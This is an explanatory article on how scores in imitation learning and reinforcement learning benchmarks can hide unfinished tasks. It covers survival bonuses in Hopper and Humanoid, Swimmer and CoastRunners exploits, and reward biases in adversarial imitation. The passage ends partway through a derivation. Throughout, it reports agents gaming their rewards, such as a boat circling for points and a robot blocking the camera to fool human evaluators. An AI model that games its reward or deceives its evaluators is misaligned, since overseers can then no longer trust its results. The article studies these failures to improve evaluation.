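# When a High Return Hides an Unfinished Task in Imitation Learning

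## Demonstrations, rewards and scores

Imitation learning trains a program to do a task from recordings of an expert, which may be a person or another program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the environment gives out at every step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, separates the two approaches on the basis that an imitation learner gets recordings but no reward. Imitation learning suits tasks that are easier to show than to define. Driving is the usual example, because plenty of people can drive well but a formula for good driving is very hard to write.

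Researchers usually use a reward to test whether the learner has picked up the task. They run the trained program in a simulator with a built-in reward function, add up the reward it collects, and count a total close to the expert's as success. But the simulator's reward function, the aims of the people behind the demonstrations, and any reward the learner inferred from those demonstrations are different things, and a program can do well on one and badly on another.

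### States, policies, rollouts and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's introduction to the subject, *Part 1*, has the standard definitions. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment (for a robot, the angles of its joints and the positions of the objects around it). An action is what the agent does next. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, now usually a neural network. An episode runs from a starting state until time is up or something ends it early, such as the robot falling over. A rollout is one recorded run of a policy over a full episode, and a demonstration is a rollout that the expert produced.

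A reward function assigns a number r to each step, and the return of a rollout is the sum:

return = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Often later rewards count for less. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ somewhere between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a kitchen robot has to put a mug into a dish rack. At every step the simulator gives a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how close the mug is to its slot, and a reward of 1 when the mug is standing in the rack. In one five-step rollout, the arm picks up the mug, carries it over and holds it just above the slot until time runs out. The rewards are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, so the return is 3.4. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590, or about 2.63.

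A return of 3.4 means little until one knows what other policies get, so papers usually report a normalised score:

normalised score = (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

Suppose the expert, who puts the mug in the rack, earns 3.6, and a random policy, which leaves the mug on the counter, earns 1.0. The hovering robot then scores 2.4 / 2.6 = 0.92, or 92% of expert performance, even though it hasn't put the mug in the rack.

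### Four families of methods

Four kinds of method matter here, and the open-source library that Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues present in *IMITATION* (2022) includes examples of each.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest approach. It trains a network to predict the expert's action in each demonstrated state, and uses no reward, given or learned. Its known weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the policy into states that the demonstrations cover badly, where it makes a larger mistake. For this reason, according to Ho and Ermon (2016) in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, cloning tends to succeed only with a lot of data. This may somewhat understate how well cloning works. Many papers make the task harder for cloning by keeping only every n-th state-action pair from the demonstrations. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection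 for Imitation Learning*, saw little practical reason to do so, and with full demonstrations and favourable tuning their cloned policies matched the expert's return on almost every task.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts cloning, which fits the policy directly, with inverse methods, which recover a reward whose best policy imitates the expert. A typical algorithm guesses a reward, runs reinforcement learning to find a good policy for it, adjusts the reward so that the expert scores higher than the policy, and repeats. This takes a lot of computation because every round contains a whole reinforcement learning problem. The learned reward is never unique, since doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement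 Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that how much the learned reward has to resemble the expert's real aims depends on its use. A wrong reward that happens to help is good enough for copying the behaviour, but not for learning what the expert was trying to achieve.

Adversarial imitation, which Ho and Ermon introduced, replaces the full inner problem with small alternating steps. The current policy produces some rollouts. A classifier, the discriminator, trains on state-action pairs from the expert and the learner, and outputs the probability D that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon defined D the other way round, as high for the learner; many later papers reverse this.) The policy then takes one reinforcement learning step, with a reward computed from D, towards behaviour that the discriminator would classify as the expert's. These steps then repeat.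 This method also learns a reward, but an unusual one, because it changes throughout training. If imitation were perfect, the discriminator could do no better than chance, D would be ½ everywhere, and the reward would be the same for every action.

The last family needs no demonstrations. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network then learned a reward that predicts the answers. If R(A) and R(B) are the sums of the learned reward over the two clips, the model of the human judge is

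P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If the predicted rewards for two clips have equal sums, the probability that a person prefers clip A is ½, and it rises to about 0.88 if clip A's sum is higher by 2. A policy trains on the learned reward at the same time, and its new behaviour supplies new clips. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks.

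Three of the four families produce a learned reward that researchers can inspect and test. Behavioural cloning doesn't learn a reward, so researchers can judge a cloned policy only by its behaviour.

### One rollout, three grades

In the earlier mug example, the robot's owner wants the mug in the rack. That is the intended task, whether or not anyone has written it as a formula, and the rollout fails at it.

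The benchmark reward is the simulator's formula, which rewards closeness. Under this formula, the same rollout has a return of 3.4, which is 0.92 of the way to the expert's. Papers tend to call the benchmark reward the "true" or "ground-truth" reward. That name is fair if it means only that the learner is trying to recover this function, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that the function captures the task.

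Suppose a discriminator has trained on demonstrations that all end with the gripper open and drawn back. A closed gripper hanging over the rack looks nothing like them, so the learned return, which is the sum of the learned reward over the same rollout, is low. This agrees with the owner's judgment, but possibly for a bad reason. If the discriminator relies on the gripper and ignores the mug, a robot that drops the mug on the floor and withdraws an open gripper will get a higher learned return.

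A learned reward can just as easily be too high. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This fooled the human evaluators, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help them judge depth.

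The benchmark reward can also understate how well an agent has done its task. In the racing game Enduro, the score comes from overtaking other cars. Christiano and colleagues wanted an agent that drove level with the other cars, and trained one to do so. An agent that does this perfectly has completed its task but gets a mediocre game score.

### Three patterns

High scores mislead in three different ways, and the remedies differ too.

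In the first case, the generous benchmark, the benchmark return is high but the task is unfinished. The hovering mug is one example. Another is any walking benchmark that adds a bonus for each step the robot stays upright, if a robot can collect most of the return by standing still. The learner may have done everything right, including copying the expert very well, because the fault is in the formula used to calculate the return.

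When a learned reward is misleading, learned return is high while benchmark return is low. Christiano and colleagues saw this in a test on the game Pong, where a program stood in for the human judge and always preferred the clip with the higher benchmark reward. They collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The reward network captured only part of what matters in the game, and agents that maximised it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score. These agents played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence over and over. In a more troubling version, called reward misidentification, the learned reward predicts held-out human judgements well but still produces bad behaviour once a policy optimises it.

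In the third pattern, the empty learned reward, the learned reward carries no information about the task, so the result doesn't come from the demonstrations. This pattern is the hardest to notice, because benchmark return is high and the robot may really be walking. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents and found strong hints of it. On tasks where better behaviour goes with longer episodes, a reward formula that is always positive did much better than the alternatives, but the advantage vanished once they corrected for episode length. They concluded that much of the learning was driven by the formula's bias rather than by imitation of the expert. A constant-reward control, which is a training run with one fixed number in place of the learned reward, tests for this directly.

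### Why experiments hide the reward and then bring it back

To spot a misleading or empty learned reward, researchers need a benchmark return to compare it with. The standard experiment provides one, and Ho and Ermon's is a good example. They took nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk, each with a coded cost function (a reward with the sign reversed). They trained an expert on that function by reinforcement learning, then gave recordings of the expert to the imitation learners but withheld the function. Finally, they used the function to score the results on a scale where the random policy is 0 and the expert is 1. On the harder physics tasks, their algorithm almost always scored at least 0.7.

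Researchers hide the reward during training because imitation is supposed to work without it. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues note in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) that using the reward to improve the policy goes against the whole paradigm. Researchers then use the reward to score the trained policy because it is easy to compute, exact and repeatable, which lets laboratories compare results.

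But the design is circular, because the expert learned its behaviour from the same formula that later grades the imitator. The score therefore can't show where the benchmark reward differs from the intended task. If the formula rewards hovering, the expert may hover too, and a faithful copy of it will score 1.0. Human demonstrators avoid this circularity because they have the task in mind and have probably never seen the formula. Orsini and colleagues found that algorithms behave so differently on human data that the best choice of reward formula changes. They warned that tests on artificial demonstrations alone may favour methods that do badly on human ones.

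The hidden reward can also influence results before the final evaluation, through the choice of an imitation algorithm's settings. Hussenot and colleagues observed that researchers commonly pick the settings that give the best benchmark return. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine tasks to test other ways of choosing. On tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand, all three algorithms performed considerably worse without the benchmark return to guide the choice of settings. The learned return was among the worst guides, usually worse than checking how closely the policy's actions matched the expert's. Comparing the states that the learner and the expert visit worked much better. Some policies picked by benchmark return outperformed the expert they were copying, which should not happen in imitation. Hussenot and colleagues attributed this to the selection process.

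Outside the laboratory, imitation learning usually has no reward function available for evaluation. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the reward function's place empty in its formal definition of the problem. Hussenot and colleagues point out that anyone who had an accurate reward could train on it directly and would not need imitation. Some goals, such as winning a game, are easy to state as a reward, but the reward comes so rarely that demonstrations are useful to get learning started. For other tasks, a person or a script can at least judge whether a rollout succeeded, which gives a success rate, the share of rollouts that pass a stated test. For the rest, Christiano and colleagues wrote that the cases where their method would be practically useful are those without a reward function, and that one can only evaluate the behaviour qualitatively in those cases.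 They did so by stating a goal in ordinary language and showing videos.

### Other meanings of "misspecification"

A reward given for something other than the intended task is usually called "misspecified". In the imitation literature, the word also has two other meanings, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses "misspecification" to mean that no setting of the learner's policy would reproduce what the expert does. For example, a self-driving car has different sensors from a human driver, and a humanoid robot has different joints from the person it copies. A better algorithm or more computing power does not remove the resulting error, which can occur even when the reward is perfect. A robot hand that is too stiff to let go of the mug cleanly will fail at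 the rack however well the task is defined.

Skalse and Abate use "misspecification" to mean a wrong model of the demonstrator. Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume something about how people's aims lead to their actions. It typically assumes that people act optimally apart from some random noise, but they don't. If R* is the person's real reward, g is the way it actually turns into behaviour and f is the way the algorithm assumes it does, the algorithm settles on some reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). When f and g differ, R_h can be far from R*. Skalse and Abate's mathematical analysis suggests that even very mild errors in f can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

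Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, give more everyday examples of how inverse reinforcement learning can misread behavior. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, an algorithm that assumes people know everything relevant will infer that the person likes walking. In another example, Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it to the last day. After six days without progress, a model that assumes she is rational assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. A model that allows for procrastination never assigns such a high probability to that explanation.

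A wrong model of the demonstrator can therefore cause a misspecified reward, and accurate predictions do little to rule this out. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person just enjoys boring work predicts the right action 99% of the time. A robot trained on the reward from that model would be rewarded for continuing the work but not for finishing it.

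## How a benchmark's own reward can pay for failure

An overly generous benchmark reward is easier to detect than a bad learned reward, because its formula is public and anyone can calculate the reward for a given behaviour. Imitation researchers often test on a small set of simulated creatures, including Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid and Swimmer, which run in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They come with Gym, OpenAI's collection of test environments, which the Farama Foundation now maintains as Gymnasium.

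### The parts of a walking reward

Hopper is a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot. The policy sets the torque at three hinges. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the documentation page for the environment, the goal is to hop forward, which here means to the right. The reward at each step is

reward = survival bonus + forward speed − control cost

The survival bonus is 1 for every step on which the Hopper is "healthy", which in practice means that its torso is higher than 0.7 metres and leans less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) either way. The reward for forward motion equals the torso's forward speed in metres per second, so moving at 1 m/s also earns 1 per step. The control cost is 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. Each torque lies between −1 and 1, so the cost never exceeds 0.003 per step and hardly matters. The episode ends when the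 Hopper falls or after 1,000 steps (8 seconds of simulated time).

A Hopper that balances on the spot for the whole episode therefore collects 1,000 in bonuses, nothing for speed, and loses at most 3 in control costs. To turn this into a normalised score, one needs reference returns for the same version of the environment. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 18.8 for a random policy and 3,226 for an "optimal" one on version 4, where, according to the Farama Foundation, the bonus, the weights and the step limit are the same as above. The result is

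(1,000 − 18.8) / (3,226 − 18.8) = 0.31

So a Hopper that never hops earns a return 31% of the way from random to expert. The table compares this rollout with other invented ones, leaves out the control cost, and assumes the expert stays upright for all 1,000 steps.

| Rollout | Survival bonus | Speed reward | Return | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.31 |
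| Hops at the expert's speed, falls after 310 steps | 310 | 690 | 1,000 | 0.31 |
| Moves at half the expert's speed for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,113 | 2,113 | 0.65 |
| Expert | 1,000 | 2,226 | 3,226 | 1.00 |

A return of 1,000 could come from a policy that stands still or from one that hops well but falls after two and a half seconds, and someone trying to fix the policy would want to know which.

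Probably no one would mistake a score of 0.31 for a solved task. The problem is worse in Humanoid, because its bonus is larger. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, point out that version 1 of Humanoid gives a reward of 5 per step, so standing still produces a return of almost 5,000, and falling forward at the end produces slightly more. Earlier papers had measured how fast an algorithm learns Humanoid by how long it took to reach a return of 2,500 or 5,280. Mania and colleagues did not think these thresholds meant much for locomotion, and used 6,000 instead. The problem persists in later work. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* normalises Humanoid version 4 with a random return of 120 and an optimal return of 5,165. If the bonus is still 5 per step, a motionless humanoid scores 0.97.

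Mania and colleagues ran into this problem with a very simple training method, a random search over policies in which each action is a weighted sum of the state variables. With the bonus in place, the search found policies that stood still for a thousand steps, so the researchers subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for the final evaluation. Even then, some of their humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl, because the speed term rewards movement in one direction, whatever the gait.

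Dropping the bonus from training can make it harder for an agent to learn. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step on a two-legged walker trained with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A bonus of 1 worked much better than the other two. Without a bonus, the agent struggled to discover a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5 it exploited the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward. Removing the bonus therefore hurt TD3, although it helped random search. *Learning to Locomote* also graded all the policies without the bonus, however they were trained. This seems better than including it in the score, since a bonus that helps a policy learn to walk need not count towards its final grade.

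### Swimmers that curl up

The best-known evidence that standard returns can hide bad behaviour comes from Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. Their main subject was reproducibility. They trained four popular reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG, ACKTR, PPO and TRPO, on four of the Gym creatures, five times each with different random seeds. These are the mean returns for Swimmer and Hopper, with 95% confidence intervals:

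| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 31 (21 to 46) | 50 (42 to 55) | 107 (101 to 118) | 214 (141 to 287) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 2,546 (1,875 to 3,217) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) |

Swimmer is a chain of three sticks in a liquid, and its reward comes from swimming forward fast. Henderson and colleagues noticed that it can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without swimming. Three of the four algorithms averaged less than that. TRPO averaged more, though the lower end of its interval is only just above 130. A learning curve that climbs to 130 looks like successful training, and Henderson and colleagues needed video replays to see that Swimmer wasn't swimming.

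On Hopper, a policy that experiments with its movements tends to fall, and a fall ends all further reward. Surviving until time runs out is therefore a local optimum, meaning a behaviour that small changes only make worse. Henderson and colleagues report that DDPG learned to do this, surviving for around 1,000 steps with a return of about 1,000. However, their table gives DDPG a mean return of 1,632 on Hopper, which is more than a motionless Hopper can earn, so at least some of the five runs moved forward. DDPG also had the highest mean of the four algorithms on HalfCheetah, at 5,037, and Henderson and colleagues say it would be unfair to show only that result.

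They concluded that researchers should publish demonstrations of the learned policy in action along with the returns. Otherwise a paper can report an algorithm's progress towards a local optimum as if it were progress towards the desired behaviour.

Henderson and colleagues blamed the Swimmer problem on the dynamics of the watery environment. Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer*, found a more specific cause. The environment measures speed at the swimmer's neck, its foremost joint, instead of at its centre of mass. By throwing its tail forward, the swimmer can give its neck a burst of speed at the start, but then it gets stuck. Over 1,000 steps, this produces a lower total reward than swimming steadily. But the algorithms were training with a discount factor γ of 0.99 or lower, and 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004, so rewards late in the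 episode counted for almost nothing and the early burst gave the best discounted return.

When Franceschetti and colleagues raised the discount factor γ to 0.9999, all four algorithms they tried reached returns above 300 with a snake-like stroke, although two were somewhat unstable. Their explanation is more convincing than the earlier one because changing a single number fixes the problem. It also means the benchmark is less to blame, because the undiscounted return ranks real swimming (over 300) far above flailing (130) and misleads only readers who don't know that 300 is possible.

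An imitation experiment that scores imitators relative to an expert's return builds that ignorance into its scale. If a laboratory had used a typical PPO swimmer from 2017 as its expert, an imitator with a return of 107 would have scored a perfect 1.0.

### A boat that never finishes

In Hopper and Swimmer, doing the task properly still gets the most reward, but this isn't true of every benchmark. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players generally understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming the score would reflect finishing the race.

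The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, and it never finished the course. Yet its score was on average 20% higher than human players' and, according to OpenAI, higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

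OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly all human players would try to finish. This might well change the agent's behaviour, but the benchmark would still score circling higher. Suppose a laboratory uses the circling agent as its reference expert and a random policy scores about zero. An imitator that perfectly copies average human players then gets 1 / 1.2, or 0.83, and one that circles the lagoon gets 1.0. A laboratory that chooses between them by benchmark return will choose the one that doesn't finish.

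### Matching the speed without matching the motion

Schroecker and Isbell (2020) argue in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that the Gym locomotion tasks are also "easily exploited" as imitation tests. They say most of the reward comes from velocity in one direction, which the learner observes. In Hopper, for instance, one of the eleven observed numbers is the torso's forward speed. In Humanoid, the speed may show up in several of the observed numbers, so even their plain average could be a noisy copy of the reward.

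If the reward is a weighted sum of observed quantities, any policy that matches the expert's averages of those quantities will earn the same return. On Hopper, a policy scores 1.0 if it stays up and averages 2.2 m/s. The discriminator in adversarial imitation can lead a learner to that score by detecting one number, without learning anything about how the expert moves its leg. Schroecker and Isbell note that Ho and Ermon's algorithm can solve Humanoid from fewer than a dozen disconnected snapshots of the expert. They find this impressive, but also clear evidence that the agent isn't learning to imitate the motion.

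The share of return that comes from speed depends on the simulated robot and the expert. In the Hopper table above, speed accounts for 69% of the expert's return. On Humanoid, the survival bonus adds at most 5,000, so it could account for nearly all of an expert's return of 5,165, but less than half of the average return of over 11,500 from the best policies that Mania and colleagues found.

Schroecker and Isbell built harder versions of HalfCheetah and Humanoid. They removed horizontal velocities from the observations and let episodes continue after a fall, because early termination can favour a learner that is rewarded simply for lasting longer. On the new HalfCheetah, Ho and Ermon's algorithm still came close to the expert with a single demonstration. On the new Humanoid, it could learn to walk from about as many demonstrations as in the original work, though with more data from each,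 and it performed much worse with fewer. Schroecker and Isbell's own method needed only one demonstration.

So the older algorithm was not relying entirely on shortcuts. It is hard to say more because the new versions change both the observations and the termination rule at once. An experiment that hid only the velocities would show how much of the usual score depends on observing them.

### What an average hides

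All of these returns are averages over episodes, and an average can also hide failures. Suppose two delivery robots are graded on a scale where the expert gets 100. Robot A is fast and scores 120 when it arrives, but it arrives in only 70% of episodes and scores 0 in the others, so it averages 84. Robot B is slow but always arrives and scores 80, which ranks it below Robot A.

A: 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 0 = 84

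B: 1.0 × 80 = 80

Robot A has the higher mean return, although it fails three times in ten and Robot B never fails. With these numbers, A could fail almost one time in three and still have the higher mean. Using the median instead makes the problem worse, because A's median return is 120.

The "±" after a published average may not reveal the failures either, because papers often average each training run's episodes first and then report how much those averages differ between runs. Robot A's scores have a standard deviation of 55 across episodes, which would be a clear warning if reported. But if every run produces a robot like A, and the researchers test each on 100 episodes, the averages will typically differ by only 5 or 6 points. A reader who sees 84 ± 5.5 would reasonably think the robot always scores about 84.

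Imitation papers do report scores above 120. In the main results of *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026), one method scores 133.9 on Walker2D, where the single demonstration it copied scored 106.8. Another method in the same table averages 89.9 over four creatures, with 126.1 on Walker2D, 38.3 on HalfCheetah, and 107.7 and 87.6 on the other two. Capping its Walker2D score at the demonstration's 106.8 would lower the average to 85.1, so outscoring the expert there partly offsets the poor result on HalfCheetah.

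The simplest remedy is to publish each episode's score, or at least the share of episodes that score below a stated level. A success rate is more informative, but it requires a definition of task completion.

### When a dense reward is good enough

Rewards like Hopper's are "dense", meaning they give some feedback at nearly every step. A sparse reward is given only when the task is done. A sparse reward for finishing the race would have kept the boat from collecting reward in the lagoon. Why, then, do researchers still use dense ones?

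Benchmarks use dense rewards mostly because they are much easier to learn from. An agent that never succeeds by chance gets no information from a sparse reward. Schroecker and Isbell saw this with a simulated robot arm that had to push an object to a target and got a reward only when the object arrived. TD3 could learn the task with the original target area, but when they made the area 100 times smaller, TD3 failed to learn a useful policy without additional techniques. Dense rewards also take little computation, and they show whether a policy is improving long before it first succeeds.

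These are good reasons to train on a dense reward and to track it during training. For grading a finished policy, the defence holds only if failing behaviour can't reach the scores that count as good. Hopper passes this test at the top of its range. The survival bonus can't contribute more than 1,000, so any return R above that has to include at least R − 1,000 of speed reward. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds, which gives

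distance travelled ≥ (R − 1,000) × 0.008 metres

A return of 3,226 means that the torso moved forward by at least 17.8 metres, though perhaps awkwardly. A return of 1,000 doesn't guarantee any forward movement. On a Humanoid with a bonus of 5 per step, only returns above 5,000 guarantee it, and that threshold is just below the reference expert's return. In CoastRunners, no score is high enough to guarantee that the boat finished, because the best scores come from a boat that doesn't finish.

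Dense rewards also make results comparable, but only within one version of one environment. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, compared the Gym Hopper with the Hopper in DeepMind's Control Suite, another widely used collection. DeepMind's version has an extra joint and keeps the reward at each step between 0 and 1, so the return can't exceed the number of steps in the episode. The episode also continues after a fall, with the fallen Hopper earning 0. Two algorithms that matched or beat a third on the Gym version got no reward on DeepMind's, where the third also struggled.

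Voelcker and colleagues suspected the termination rule, so they switched it off in the Gym version. One algorithm got worse, but the other two had similar returns to before, so the rule explains only part of the gap. Their results don't show which version of Hopper is the better test, but they do show that calling an algorithm good at Hopper means little without naming the version.

### The same creatures in 2026

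Imitation papers still use these environments. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* tests on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant, and reports normalised scores on the scale of D4RL, a public collection of recorded rollouts. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives D4RL's reference returns for Hopper as −20.27 for random and 3,234.3 for the expert. With the usual bonus of 1 per step, a Hopper that stands still for a full episode gets a normalised score of 31, compared with 100 for the expert.

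With one demonstration, behavioural cloning scores 1.5 on Hopper and Ho and Ermon's algorithm scores 7.8. Both would have scored higher by not moving. The paper's own method scores 108.8, a return of about 3,520. By the formula above, its Hoppers travelled at least 20 metres on average, so for this method the high return is decent evidence of forward movement.

*FOCUS* (2026), an October paper on imitation from recordings that contain states but no actions, uses Hopper, Ant, Humanoid and a muscle-driven humanoid lower body. It runs them in a different simulator, where the Hopper expert earns 4,813, so its normalised Hopper scores can't be compared directly with scores based on an expert that earns 3,226. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) also reports scores on expert data for Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d.

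Some researchers are moving away from this kind of test. In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) complain that the field is split between single-robot code, manipulation-only collections and "toy locomotion tasks". Their benchmark has nine humanoid robots, three models of the human body and four quadruped robots, with recorded human motion for every humanoid. It compares the learner's movements with the recording on eleven quantities, such as joint positions. One of its measures, dynamic time warping, lines up two movements that unfold at different speeds before comparing them. Another, the discrete Fréchet distance, is the largest gap that remains between the movements under the best possible alignment.

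A learner can't do well on these measures by matching the expert's average speed or by standing still while the expert walks, which answers much of Schroecker and Isbell's complaint. The measures suit tasks where the goal is the movement itself, such as walking like the person in the recording. They would help less with the earlier mug and dish rack example, where an arm can follow the demonstrated path to within a centimetre and still let go of the mug too early.

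## How adversarial imitation rewards staying alive or ending early

Hopper's reward formula deliberately includes a survival bonus. In adversarial imitation, the formula that converts the discriminator's output into a reward can create a similar bonus unintentionally. With one common formula, a learner can get more reward by prolonging an episode than by finishing the task. With another, it can get more by ending the episode as fast as possible, even by crashing.

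### The training loop

Ho and Ermon's algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning, usually goes by the acronym GAIL. It starts with the expert's recorded state-action pairs, an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Train the discriminator briefly on these pairs and the expert's, which pushes its output D towards 1 on the expert's pairs and towards 0 on the learner's.
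3. Use D to compute a reward for every step the learner took.
4. Take one step of reinforcement learning on those rewards, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that adversarial imitation needs as few as 200 recorded expert steps on most of the MuJoCo tasks, but that the learner may need up to 25 million steps of its own.

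Ho and Ermon justify the loop using the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. Only one policy can have a given occupancy measure, so a learner that matches the expert's has copied the expert. But their analysis assumes that episodes go on forever. In practice an episode ends when the robot falls over or reaches its goal, and most programs then stop adding up rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that this amounts to giving a reward of zero for everything after the end. Whether ending early gives a higher return depends on the rewards the learner would have received by continuing.

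### Three reward formulas

Researchers commonly use three formulas in step 3. This is what each of them gives for a step that looks unlike the expert (D = 0.1), one the discriminator can't place (D = 0.5) and one that looks like the expert (D = 0.9), using natural logarithms:

| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
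| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

The first form is Ho and Ermon's, rewritten so that D is high for the expert. The third, the difference form, comes from AIRL, a method Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2017.

All three formulas rise with D, so they give the same ranking of two actions by how much each looks like the expert's. They differ on whether taking another step is better than ending the episode. Under −log(1 − D), every extra step raises the return, however bad the step is, and this pull towards long episodes is called survival bias. Termination bias is the pull towards short episodes under log D, where even a perfect step lowers the return. Neither bias goes away as the learner improves. If imitation were perfect and D were ½ everywhere, a learner using −log(1 − D) would still get 0.69 for each step, or 69 for a 100-step episode and 693 for a 1,000-step one (without discounting).

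### Putting off the goal

Kostrikov and colleagues show the problem with a task that has three states: state 1, state 2 and a goal, which ends the episode. From state 1, the learner can only go to state 2. From state 2, it can go to the goal or back to state 1. The expert goes from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal.

The best possible discriminator compares how often each move appears in the two sets of recordings. Moving from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the learner's, so D = ½. Moving from 2 to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the learner's, so D = ½ / (½ + ¼) = ⅔. The expert never goes back from 2 to 1, so D = 0 there. With −log(1 − D), the rewards are

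- 1 to 2: −log(½) = 0.693
- 2 to goal: −log(⅓) = 1.099
- 2 to 1: −log(1) = 0

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the two paths earn

direct: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

looping: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

So the learner gets more reward for looping than for doing exactly what the expert did. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. The ordering is the same.) The direct path wins only if

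r(1 to 2) < ((1 − γ²) / γ) × r(2 to goal)

At γ = 0.99, finishing the task earns a higher return than looping only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the last one, and here it is 63%. With these rewards, looping earns the higher return for any γ above about 0.73.

Training the discriminator further doesn't fix this. Suppose the learner copies the expert exactly, so that D is ½ for both of the expert's moves, and D is still 0 for going back. The direct path then has a return of 1.38, and one detour through state 1 raises it to 2.05, so a learner that imitated the expert perfectly would have a reason to deviate.

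Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derive a more general version. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives a reward R whenever the learner does what the expert would have done in that state, and 0 otherwise. The expert finishes in p steps. A looping learner copies the first p − 1 of them, then makes a wrong move, then a right one, then a wrong one, and so on forever. Both get the same reward for the first p − 1 steps, so only the rest matters:

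finishing: γᵖ⁻¹R

looping: γᵖR + γᵖ⁺²R + γᵖ⁺⁴R + … = γᵖR / (1 − γ²)

Looping is better when γ / (1 − γ²) > 1, or γ² + γ − 1 > 0. This holds for any γ above (√5 − 1) / 2, or about 0.618, however long the task is. Researchers use much higher values in practice. In the large study by Orsini and colleagues, discount factors between 0.97 and 0.99 worked well on every task. At 0.99, looping forever is worth about 50 times as much as the final step that completes the task.

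### A reward for what comes after the end

Since the trouble comes from the implicit zero after the end of an episode, Kostrikov and colleagues replace the zero with a learned reward. They add an artificial "absorbing state", which every finished episode enters and never leaves. They do this in the expert's recordings as well as the learner's, so the discriminator can judge whether being finished is something the expert does. In the program, this takes one extra number in the description of the state, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 everywhere else. If the reward there is r_a, ending an episode adds

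γ × r_a / (1 − γ)

to the return, or 99 × r_a when γ is 0.99.

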